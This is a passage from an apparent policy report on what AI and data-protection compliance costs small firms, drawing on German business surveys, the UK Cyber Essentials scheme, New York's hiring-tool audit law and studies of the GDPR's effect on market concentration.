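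Panel members who gave a figure for their compliance costs reported between €150 and €50,000. Even the highest is far below the €179,000 to €256,000 that the 2021 formula gives for Firm A's first year. Few of these members probably sell high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems did not yet apply. At a Commission round table with ten companies on 16 September 2025, some participants expected to pay at least €100,000 per high-risk system.

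### Who thinks the Act applies to them

Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, surveyed 604 firms by telephone between the end of June and early August 2025 and asked, "Is your company affected by the AI Act?" According to Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), 23% said they were affected as users and 1% as providers. Another 32% said no, 30% were still checking, 11% had not looked at the Act yet, and 4% didn't answer.

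In the same survey, 215 firms used AI, and the training duty already applied to all of them. Only 138 firms said that the Act affected them, so at least 77 AI users, more than a third, had not noticed that it did or were still checking.

The firms that did consider themselves affected may have made the opposite mistake and overrated their risk. When Bitkom asked how many of their AI systems would count as high-risk, 70% expected at least one, 2% expected none, and the rest couldn't or wouldn't say. About 97 firms, or 45% of all the AI users in the survey, therefore expected to have a high-risk system, while the Commission estimates that 5% to 15% of AI applications are high-risk. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a firm may use ten harmless systems and one high-risk one, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many firms did overrate their risk. Employees in Schnitzer and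 colleagues' study similarly struggled to classify their own projects.

A firm that wrongly thinks the law doesn't apply to it won't open the checklist, and one that wrongly thinks its chatbot is high-risk may pay for work nobody requires.

In Bitkom's survey, 93% of affected firms (about 128, or a fifth of the sample) expected high or very high effort. The survey took place a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply, so the figure could only reflect expectations. Among all 604 firms, 56% thought that the Act brought German companies more disadvantages than advantages.

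The survey excluded firms with fewer than 20 staff, so neither Firm A nor Firm B could have taken part. Bitkom's report also doesn't break down the answers on the AI Act by firm size.

Bitkom's repeat survey, *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), found that 57% of firms used AI, up from 36% a year earlier. The survey covered 603 firms, again with at least 20 staff, and a growing number felt held back by European rules, according to the dpa-AFX report *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026). Some complaints concern older law, such as data protection. In Bitkom's *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026), half of firms said data protection hindered their use of AI, and documentation duties caused the most effort.

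### Short of time and know-how

The best German survey that includes the smallest firms is the Bundesnetzagentur's *KI in Unternehmen* (2025), which is unrelated to Engels and Scheufen's study of the same title. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy, has been preparing to help enforce the AI Act in Germany. It took 8,036 addresses from a credit agency's database rather than a membership list, and its contractor interviewed 808 firms of all sizes from October to December 2024. The interviews lasted about 11 minutes, and the regulator weighted the answers by industry and size to match German business as a whole.

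Firms that used AI, planned to or were thinking about it said which factors limited their use:

| Limiting factor | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 66% |
| Lack of specialists or know-how | 59% |
| Legal uncertainty | 54% |
| Lack of acceptance among staff | 30% |
| Lack of budget | 23% |
| Inadequate equipment | 15% |

Money is near the bottom of the obstacles firms report, which is surprising given how much people argue over the cost of compliance. But the question was about using AI in general, and a text generator costs little. Firms that needed a quality management system would probably rank money higher. For a firm like B, which only has to understand what it has bought, the main shortages are time and know-how, and an assessment list requires both.

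Legal uncertainty also affects firms that haven't started using AI, but it is only part of why firms don't use it. About a third of all firms in the survey saw no possible use for AI. The few that had tried it and given it up most often cited lack of time (59%), missed goals (58%) and lack of specialists (50%).

The regulator also asked firms that used or planned to use AI whether they did anything to build their employees' AI skills. It asked a few months before the training duty began, so the answers show what firms did without a legal obligation. The last column is what remains after subtracting the others.

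| Staff | Training for all affected employees | For some | For none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | just under a third | 9% | about 60% |
| 10 to 49 | 17% | 27% | 56% |
| 50 to 249 | 14% | 44% | 42% |
| 250 or more | just under a third | 46% | just over 20% |

The smallest firms are as likely as the largest to train all their staff, probably because that can mean two people taking the same online course. Those that don't train everyone mostly offer no training. A large firm can select a few employees to train, but a firm with five staff has few to choose from. More than half of the firms in the second row, which includes firms the size of A and B, offered no training.

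Of the kinds of help on offer, firms liked other companies' experiences best (78%), followed by information and training (76%). Help with meeting legal requirements got 64%. These answers suggest that the EU research projects that wrote worked examples for ALTAI were right to show firms how others had filled in the list.

An older survey suggests that firms become interested in AI rules only once they have some experience with AI. *Stakeholders' requirements* (2023), from the EU project Pre-PAI, describes a survey of companies, public bodies and innovation centres, which received 281 complete responses between January and June 2023. It asked what they wanted from AI-on-Demand, an existing European online platform whose further development the project was planning. Companies that knew AI well wanted services on trustworthiness and regulation, among many other things. The rest mostly wanted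 suppliers, success stories, basic training and coaching. An ethics checklist may therefore come too early for beginners, although many of its questions would be most useful when a firm is choosing a supplier.

### How firms say they cope

A small firm faced with an assessment list has roughly six options. The surveys give a usable share of firms for only two of them, doing nothing and delaying. The table shows the nearest figures.

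| What a firm can do | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Leave it undone | 11% had not looked at the AI Act (Bitkom, summer 2025) |
| Delay | 30% were still checking whether the Act affected them (Bitkom, summer 2025) |
| Give it to one person | No share; 5% of firms deliberately hired people with AI skills (Bitkom, summer 2025) |
| Buy advice | No share; legal and consultancy fees were among the main costs (Commission's SME panel) |
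| Rely on the supplier | No share |
| Narrow the product to avoid the high-risk class | No share; 2% of affected firms expected no high-risk system (Bitkom, summer 2025) |

Internal rules for generative AI, such as what staff may type into a chatbot, are also uncommon, though they are much easier to write than a full assessment. Only 23% of firms in Bitkom's 2025 survey had any. Another 31% planned to write some, and 16% had decided against it. Bitkom's chart gives 24% for firms that had never considered the matter. The accompanying text gives 36%, which can't be right because the shares would then add up to more than 100%.

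Some firms would be unable to complete a checklist about their AI systems because they don't know which ones their staff use. In the same survey, 25% knew that employees used generative AI that the firm had not provided, and another 17% assumed so.

Few firms hire specialists, so the work must usually fall to existing staff or outsiders. About a third of startups in the startup ethics survey had sought expert advice, but this was before the AI Act. The German AI Association (2026) cites a mid-sized industrial AI company that said it spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants for compliance, "without any of this generating real value for the product". It also cites a legal software firm that counted about a thousand pages of rules and found them too much for a small organisation to study. Both accounts come from anonymous interviews that Hacker, Kilian and Costas held for the Bertelsmann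 Stiftung, a German foundation. The association calls them representative, but two interviews are too few to establish that.

The missing figure on narrowed products is the most unfortunate gap. Firm A could drop its ranking function and sell software that only files applications and schedules interviews, which would probably take the software out of the high-risk class. Recruiters would get a less useful product, and applicants would no longer depend on a machine's ranking. Questions about "effort" miss this decision, because a firm that has removed the risky feature may report no effort.

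Some firms presumably now ask a chatbot to draft their questionnaire answers. Three quarters of the AI users that the Bundesnetzagentur interviewed already used AI to produce text, speech, images or code. These surveys did not ask about questionnaires, so we don't know how many firms do this. It would save time, but it would also make it easier to describe a safeguard that doesn't exist.

### Samples, wording and intentions

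Trade bodies tend to survey their own members. Wirtschaftskammer Österreich's *UBIT-Radar 2026* (2026) found that 76% of nearly 2,200 responding firms used AI or planned to, but all of them belonged to the chamber's association for consulting, accounting and IT, where AI is unusually useful. The partners in Pre-PAI also sent their questionnaire to their own contacts. Surveying more firms from the same groups would not make the results more representative.

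Bitkom's sample is better, since it represents firms with at least 20 staff across the economy. Its figure for AI use in 2026 is still 20 points higher than the 37% that Destatis, the national statistics office, reported. Part of the gap must arise because Bitkom leaves out smaller firms. Bitkom does not always overstate AI use, though. For 2024 it reported 20%, while the regulator found 29% late that year in a sample that included the smallest firms, which use AI least.

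Wording can distort the results more than sampling does. Two thirds of the AI users in the regulator's survey had implemented their AI applications mostly or almost entirely with their own resources, and the report describes them as having developed the applications themselves. If so, about a fifth of all German firms would be AI developers, yet only 1% of the firms in Bitkom's survey saw themselves as providers under the AI Act. The regulator's question covered everything from analysing needs to choosing a model and maintaining it, so a shop owner who set up a chatbot alone could answer "our own resources". Nearly half of the AI users had invested nothing in AI in the previous financial year, which is hard to reconcile with developing it. Most of these firms almost certainly buy AI tools or use free ones, like Firm B.

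People also report preferences they don't act on. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, 93% of firms said they would prefer AI from Germany. Yet among those using generative AI, 70% used ChatGPT, 28% Microsoft Copilot, 22% Google Gemini and 0.3% the German provider Aleph Alpha. Similarly, a firm's statement that it will complete an assessment next year, or leave Europe because of the AI Act, may not predict what it does.

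These preferences matter for the worry that compliance moves business toward large providers. Large American companies already had most of the generative AI business by 2025, before the high-risk rules applied, so the Act could not be the only cause of their dominance in a later survey. None of these surveys reports how many small providers lost a customer because their documents weren't ready.

The nearest evidence is about contracts. The German AI Association warns that large buyers can use contracts to pass their duties on to small providers, even when the provider has no control over how the buyer uses the system. The association represents AI companies, so it would raise this point even if the practice were rare. But many SME associations answering the Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus in autumn 2025 asked it to keep the essential digital rules, because they said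 those rules had given small firms a level playing field.

The surveys contain only one hint about whether compliance changes products. Members of the European Commission's SME panel listed updates to technical processes or systems among their main costs, alongside staff and legal fees. The Commission didn't ask what the updates were, so they could have been new tests for bias or new folders for log files.

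## Two schemes with measured results: Cyber Essentials and New York's hiring audits

The surveys don't show whether an AI checklist changes what a small firm does, and almost no one has followed up with firms to find out.

Two schemes offer better evidence. Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for computer security, doesn't concern AI, but firms fill in the questionnaire themselves, most of them are small, and there are figures on their insurance claims. New York City's Local Law 144, which does concern AI, requires employers to publish a bias audit of their automated hiring tools, and researchers have counted how many did.

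### Five controls and a reviewer

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014 to protect organisations against simple attacks from the internet, the kind that need little skill. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs it with the National Cyber Security Centre. According to DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a certified organisation must have five controls in place:

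- Firewalls: outsiders can reach only the services that have to be on the internet.
- Secure configuration: computers and network devices run only what they need for their job.
- User access control: every account belongs to an authorised person and opens only what that person needs.
- Malware protection: the organisation stops harmful or untrusted software from running.
- Security updates: staff install fixes for known weaknesses, within 14 days of release.

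The organisation completes an online questionnaire, a board member signs it off, and one of more than 340 licensed certification bodies reviews the answers and supporting documents. A certificate lasts a year. For the higher tier, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's equipment. ALTAI has no outside review or testing, since only the firm sees its own results.

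CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials statistics* gives the latest uptake figures. CyberSmart sells certification, but it uses the official certificate counts that the UK government publishes quarterly in *Cyber Essentials management information*.

| Staff | Certificates, July 2025 to June 2026 | As a share of UK businesses with employees | Share that also got Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 16,555 | 1.44% | 28% |
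| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.38% | 30% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 40% |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% | 50% |

The figures in the third column are probably slightly too high, because charities and public bodies also get certificates. Still, about one in fourteen firms the size of A and B has one, compared with half of large firms. The gap has narrowed slightly since April 2023, as the number of certificates has nearly doubled for organisations with fewer than 50 staff and grown by about half for large ones.

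### What certified firms changed

DSIT hired the research company Pye Tait to evaluate the scheme. In late 2023, Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one, and interviewed 33 from the first group.

About half of those interviewed said certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. The owner of one microenterprise, a mechanical engineer who had set up the firm's security alone, went through certification with a local IT specialist and found "interesting holes". A small firm discovered open ports on its network that it had never thought about. A large company learned it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their life. Kirbys, a firm of solicitors with fewer than 50 staff, added a second login step for remote workers, cut back administrator rights and disabled the ports on its desktop computers.

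None of the ALTAI studies recorded changes like these to equipment and working habits. But most of the organisations already had some security measures in place. When Pye Tait asked how far they would have put each control in place without the scheme, the average answers were between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10, and small firms answered much like large ones. Respondents probably overstated this, as DSIT acknowledges.

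Marl International, a lighting manufacturer with 50 to 249 staff, found at its self-assessment that it already met about 90% of the requirements, so the questionnaire was mainly useful for the remaining 10%. When the firm later moved up to Cyber Essentials Plus, the outside assessor found further faults that it had missed.

About three quarters of certified organisations had also taken security measures beyond the five controls, though microenterprises were less likely to than larger organisations. Two interviewees called the basic certificate a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts, so the outside review doesn't rule out box-ticking.

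Certification has a yearly fee, but the organisations interviewed complained most about paying for the changes they had to make. Several found renewal harder each year, possibly because the scheme's managers keep updating the controls. The smallest firms struggle most with cost, time and expertise, especially if they have no IT staff or outside consultant. *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme day to day, mentions a programme that paid for 311 small and vulnerable organisations to reach the Plus level. In an earlier evaluation, 58% of users thought certification was good value for money.

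Survey opinions can't show whether certification makes firms safer. Among certified organisations, 97% were confident they could withstand a simple attack, compared with 92% of those that had never been certified. Certification bodies also forwarded many of the survey invitations, so respondents may be organisations that got on well with their assessors.

### Ninety-two per cent fewer insurance claims

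Insurance claims are a better measure, because a firm has to suffer a loss before it makes one. In October 2024 the minister for cybersecurity said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim and that the government could now prove the scheme worked, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. IASME gives the same figure.

DSIT published its evaluation on the day of the speech, with a lower figure of 80%. The National Cyber Security Centre calculated this from 2022 claims, comparing certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy. The higher figure probably reflects a later year. DSIT does not report how many claims the 80% is based on, and if there were few, a handful more or fewer would change the percentage substantially.

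Neither figure proves that the certificate works, because more careful firms may be more likely to get certified. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and careful firms make one claim a year per hundred firms while careless firms make ten. If nine in ten certified firms are careful but only one in ten uncertified firms is, certified firms will still make 79% fewer claims (1.9 a year per hundred firms, compared with 9.1).

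Some of Pye Tait's results suggest that this happens. Certified organisations rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for uncertified ones, although certification may have taught them to worry. They also gave high marks to what they would have done anyway, which suggests the same thing.

Their reasons for joining suggest the opposite. The main reason was a contract requirement for 35% and a customer's demand for another 17%. Only 16% joined mainly to improve their security, and among microenterprises only 9%. A firm that gets certified so that it can sell to a ministry is not necessarily more careful than other firms. It may still differ from them in other ways, for example by already having procedures from earlier government work.

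The best check would be to follow the same firms before and after certification. Pye Tait considered this but chose the comparison survey, partly because it was quicker. The closest evidence comes from St James's Place, a wealth manager that requires all its partner practices to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. It reported around 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME. Because every practice had to certify, the drop can't be explained by careful practices choosing to do so. But the company was praising its own policy in the scheme operator's brochure, and it may have tightened other security measures at the same time.

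Technical evidence also supports the controls themselves. DSIT cites a 2019 study of 20 SMEs by Such and colleagues. Of the 137 known weaknesses that applied to these firms, the five controls fully dealt with 69% and partly dealt with another 29%. So the controls should prevent many attacks on a firm that really uses them, and the certificate very likely has some effect on claims, but it is unknown how much of the 80% or 92% it accounts for.

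### One ratio for each group of applicants

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Any private employer in New York City that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If Firm A's ranking software selected 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women would be 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool,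 although other discrimination laws still apply.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how many employers had complied by the autumn of 2023. They had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each site.

| | Employers | Audit found | Notice to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
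| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, because employers had put the documents in footers, lists of frequently asked questions or downloadable files. More audits have since been published. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 published by November 2024 and also found them hard to locate and read.

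### Why a missing audit proves nothing

These figures don't show that 373 of the 391 employers broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, and those that do can lawfully send their notice by email. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers can therefore count the employers that complied but not those that failed to.

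The city's definition of an automated tool makes this worse. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore buy the same software from Firm A, and only one would need an audit, because its recruiters give the ranking more weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The AI Act, by contrast, treats Firm A's ranking software as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

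Employers also have a reason to avoid coverage by the law or to withhold their audits. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, while publishing nothing carries little risk. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, all but nine of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and never published it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the researchers began their search. The published audits are therefore probably the more favorable ones, and they can't be used to judge whether hiring in New York has become fairer.

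### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and published the findings in December 2025. The department had trouble spotting employers that did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

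*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, gives the details. City staff reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the state's auditors called the city's helpline 12 times about the law, operators sent three of the calls to the right place.

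Applicants can hardly complain about a tool nobody has told them about, so two complaints are weak evidence that employers behave well. The law's penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day could add up to $547,500 in a year, which would ruin a firm of twelve people, but in practice an employer that published nothing was unlikely to be penalized.

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and more reviews on its own initiative. The department also has more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. It warns of future investigations, though law firms tend to make these sound imminent.

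### Small employers and their suppliers

The studies contain little evidence about small employers. Wright and colleagues drew their sample from companies that had hired Cornell graduates and from the country's top 100 providers of internships, so it leans toward large employers and professional jobs, and they don't report results by company size. A twelve-person business in New York that uses ranking software has the same duties as a bank but is less likely to have a lawyer who knows about them.

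Most employers rent these tools, and the city has no power over suppliers based elsewhere, so the law puts the duty on the buyer. The buyer usually knows as little about the software as the Norwegian marketplace did about its recommender, and the auditor can't see the training data either.

Many buyers rely on their supplier for the audit. The 18 audits that the students found included only 13 different reports, because some employers had posted the one their supplier provided. Employers may pool their data with other customers of the same supplier, but Wright and colleagues read the rules as requiring each employer to publish its own report. A month after the law took effect, they had found 19 audits, five of them published by suppliers that had no duty to do so, presumably to reassure customers. A supplier like Firm A could do the same, but it would have to spread the auditor's fee over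 fewer customers.

Some employers changed their hiring practices without publishing anything. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found others that had given up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Dropping the tools reduces suppliers' sales, but it makes hiring fairer only if the recruiters who take over are less biased than the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit the recruiters.

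### The British checklist that never came out

DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool Self Assessment* (2024) was the British government's attempt at something like Cyber Essentials for AI management. It was a draft questionnaire, meant mainly for startups and SMEs, and DSIT invited comments on it from November 2024 to January 2025. It drew on longer AI management frameworks that small firms find hard to use. The questions covered how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and data handling, rather than any particular product. DSIT planned to turn the questionnaire into an interactive decision tree, loosely based on a tool that prepares firms for Cyber Essentials.

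DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* summarises the 65 responses. Most respondents liked the draft and its structure. Their complaints resemble those about ALTAI. The language was too technical for people without AI expertise, some questions called for subjective answers, and firms that had bought their AI could not answer questions about its training data or bias. Several thought the questions assumed more formal management than a small firm needs. Respondents suggested separate routes through the tool based on a firm's size and whether it builds or buys AI.

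DSIT had also considered requiring companies that sell AI to the government to use the tool, which is how Cyber Essentials got many of its users. An overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that this would push firms to manage AI better. But most also thought it could harm competition, because larger companies would find it easier to comply and might win more of the contracts. Some pointed out that someone would have to check the answers.

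In February 2026 DSIT announced that it would not publish the tool or make it a condition of government contracts. It plans simpler guidance for SMEs that use AI, perhaps with templates and case studies. So what would have been the most useful experiment here, testing whether a Cyber Essentials for AI would change anything, did not take place.

### Length, precision, review, buyers and fines

The table compares the two schemes and the abandoned draft on the features that might matter.

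| | Cyber Essentials | Local Law 144 | AI Management Essentials (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Five technical controls | One ratio per group of applicants | How a firm manages AI |
| Who decides whether a firm must do it | Often the customer | The employer | The firm, unless the government had required it |
| Outside check | Review of answers; tests for Plus | Auditor whom the employer pays | None |
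| Who asks for the result | Customers and some insurers | Job applicants, in theory | Possibly the government as a buyer |
| Cost of not doing it | Lost contracts | Fines, rarely a real threat before 2026 | None |

Length doesn't explain the difference. New York asks employers for only a few ratios once a year, less than any other scheme in this reference, yet few employers published them. A short list may help a small firm start, but only if the firm thinks the list applies to it.

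Precise questions seem to matter more. An outsider can check a firm's update records to see whether it installed a fix within 14 days. Nobody can check "adequate" fairness that way, and four assessors of the Norwegian recommender gave the same product very different scores. New York's ratio is as precise as anything in Cyber Essentials, but whether an employer must calculate it depends on how much weight recruiters give a score, and the employer can answer that question as it likes.

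Both schemes have an outside reviewer, but at different points. In Cyber Essentials, a firm can't show customers a certificate until someone has accepted its answers. In New York, the auditor's work ends with a report to the employer, who can set it aside. The city's one finding, compared with the Comptroller's 17, also shows that reviewers differ, and a careless one adds cost but catches little.

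Customers may be the strongest influence. Certified organisations told Pye Tait that a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required Cyber Essentials. The certificate also made it easier for Kirbys to get separate insurance against cyberattacks. A firm therefore benefits from a good result, while a poor one stays between the firm and its assessor until the firm has fixed the fault. In New York, an employer gains very little from a good result, and poor results are public. Job applicants, the intended readers, can only decide not to apply.

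Local Law 144 provides for fines but produced few audits. Those fines did less than the prospect of losing a contract did under Cyber Essentials, which has no fines for firms that stay out. This may change if New York begins to investigate, which would also make it easier to tell whether the problem is the law's design or only its enforcement.

These two schemes can't show which feature matters most, because they differ in nearly every feature and in subject. Security has known faults with known repairs, whereas a ratio of 0.7 shows an employer that something is wrong with a hiring tool but not how to fix it. Cyber Essentials also looks better partly because its measured results are insurance claims among the firms that joined. Its uptake among firms with 10 to 49 staff is 7%, not far above the 5% of New York employers with an audit online.

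Relying on customers also has drawbacks for small suppliers. Of the certified organisations, 69% said the certificate had made them more competitive, though microenterprises said so less often than small and medium-sized firms. Some certified suppliers still had to fill in each customer's own security questionnaire in full. The 69% also excludes firms that never obtained the certificate, such as any that gave up on a contract because they couldn't afford to qualify.

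## Data-protection law and the shift toward large providers

Surveys of certified firms miss those that gave up, so they can't show whether a compliance rule moves business toward large suppliers. That requires following a whole market from before the rule until some time after it. Nobody seems to have done this for an AI assessment duty, but several teams have done it for the GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018.

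### How a fixed cost changes a market

The argument that compliance favours large firms rests mainly on fixed costs, which a firm pays however much it sells. Suppose Firm A, the twelve-person company whose software ranks job applicants, spends €100,000 a year on assessment, the middle of the most favourable range in the earlier cost estimates. With 100 customers, it spends €1,000 per customer, while a competitor with the same bill and 10,000 customers spends €10. If Firm A raises its price by €1,000, some customers will leave, so it has to cover most of the cost from its profit.

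The smallest firm that can afford this follows from a simple formula:

Smallest viable revenue = yearly fixed cost ÷ profit margin before that cost

With €1 million in revenue and a 10% margin, Firm A can just cover a fixed cost of €100,000. A firm half its size would lose money unless it raised its prices or cut other costs. The higher the fixed cost, the fewer firms a market of a given size can support.

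Large firms often already have lawyers and security staff, so their extra compliance costs may be lower. An employer that fears a lawsuit may also choose a large supplier because its documents are ready, even if a smaller firm's software treats applicants more fairly.

The GDPR is an imperfect test of this argument. Like an AI assessment, it requires firms to keep records and carry out impact assessments, and some must appoint a data protection officer. But unlike an assessment list, it also limits what firms may do with personal data and often requires them to ask for consent.

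### Websites dropped suppliers and kept Google

Websites depend on outside suppliers for advertising, visitor statistics, videos and social media buttons. A visitor's browser contacts each supplier directly, so an outsider can see which ones a site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be visiting from France.

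They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in per cent. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal suppliers scores 100. A supplier's share here is its share of all links between sites and suppliers, not of revenue.

| | Before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
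|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per site | 14.5 | −14% | +0.3% |
| Advertising suppliers per site | 4.4 | −24% | −6% |
| HHI, all suppliers | 146 | +17% | +0.6% |
| HHI, advertising suppliers | 348 | +25% | +6% |

The published version of *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) puts the drop in suppliers at 15%. About three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline.

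Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration. Without them, the index fell from 46 to 43. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's in 98.9% of cases. Google still lost business in absolute terms. Its visitor statistics tool, for example, fell from 78% of the sites to 72%, but smaller suppliers lost proportionally more.

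Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites prefer large suppliers either because their products are better or because they seem legally safer. Ease of compliance alone can't explain the choice. In 2018 neither Google nor Facebook had joined the industry's standard for passing on users' consent, so sites that kept them had extra compliance work. Most sites kept them anyway, probably because they valued the advertising income and the audience more than simpler compliance.

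Concentration among suppliers rose by similar amounts on sites that had installed a consent tool (20%) and on those that had not (17%). Consent therefore does not explain the increase, even though economists had predicted that people would share data more readily with companies they knew, which would help large suppliers. The kind of data mattered more, with concentration rising by 19% among suppliers likely to use personal data and by 6% among the rest.

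By the end of 2018 the overall increase in concentration had disappeared, and of the four largest categories of supplier only advertising remained more concentrated. This may mean that the effect was temporary, or that sites relaxed when they weren't punished. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The use of suppliers had also been growing for years, which makes the later figures hard to interpret. Johnson and colleagues therefore put most weight on the first week. They had no price data, so they can't say whether the larger suppliers used their position to charge more.

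Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found fewer links to suppliers and higher concentration among them. Sites aimed at visitors outside the EU also reduced their links, although the law did not apply to them.

### A third of apps disappeared, but perhaps not because of the law

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%.

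The app disappearances are weaker evidence of the GDPR's effect than they appear. According to a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Google began its first large purge of outdated apps in 2018, after announcing new technical requirements in December 2017. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day, about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop.

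Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies, but dated the relevant changes to long before or long after the GDPR. Their best argument is that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, were about twice as likely as other apps to disappear within a quarter (30% versus 16%). However, Google was also removing apps that asked for sensitive data without a privacy policy, which could produce the same pattern.

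Comparing countries doesn't show whether the law caused apps to disappear. Within a year, 42% of apps by EU developers were gone, but so were 38% to 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Either the law affected developers worldwide or something else caused the losses.

The fall in new apps is more convincing because it also happened in Apple's store. Each store went from about 200,000 new apps a quarter to about half that by late 2018. The fall began before May 2018, perhaps because developers knew the law was coming, or perhaps because the market was cooling anyway.

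The study counts apps, not firms, so neither result shows that business moved to large developers. The apps that disappeared had only about 3.3% of usage, so their users can't have added much to anyone else's market share. The apps that never appeared matter more, because the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, and some of the missing apps might have grown into competitors.

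Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. When asked about the difficulties of complying, 85% named administrative burdens, 48% named additional costs and 36% said they didn't know enough about the rules. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey included only developers still in business, so it probably understates the exits. But 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue, a problem separate from paperwork.

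### New posts at AI startups and costlier data

In *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups*, Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2020) found that AI startups with customers in Europe were significantly more likely than others to create a new role or move resources because of the GDPR. Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, reports the shares from this research in its commentary *GDPR and constraints for AI startups* as about 70% for creating a role, 63% for moving resources and about three quarters for deleting data.

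A new post is the clearest example of a fixed cost. One extra person adds 8% to the staff of a twelve-person firm and less than 0.1% to the staff of a 1,200-person firm. But the figures don't show that each role was full-time, and the research covered only startups, so it can't show whether they lost business to larger firms. In the interviews described earlier, eight people from small organisations and others said that privacy law had not substantially changed their work.

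The study with the best comparison group concerns cloud computing, the renting of storage and computing power over the internet. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) uses seven years of records from one large cloud provider to compare firms operating only in the EU with similar American firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and used 15% less computing power.

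Demirer and colleagues estimated from these choices that the law had made data 22% more expensive for the average firm, and 28% more expensive in the software industry. The increase was smaller for larger firms. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because most firms spend little on data compared with everything else.

These are the most careful estimates of the GDPR's cost, but they cover only costs that grow with the amount of data, such as answering deletion requests. They leave out fixed costs, such as those of a data protection officer or a new management system, which are the part of the GDPR's cost that most resembles an AI assessment.

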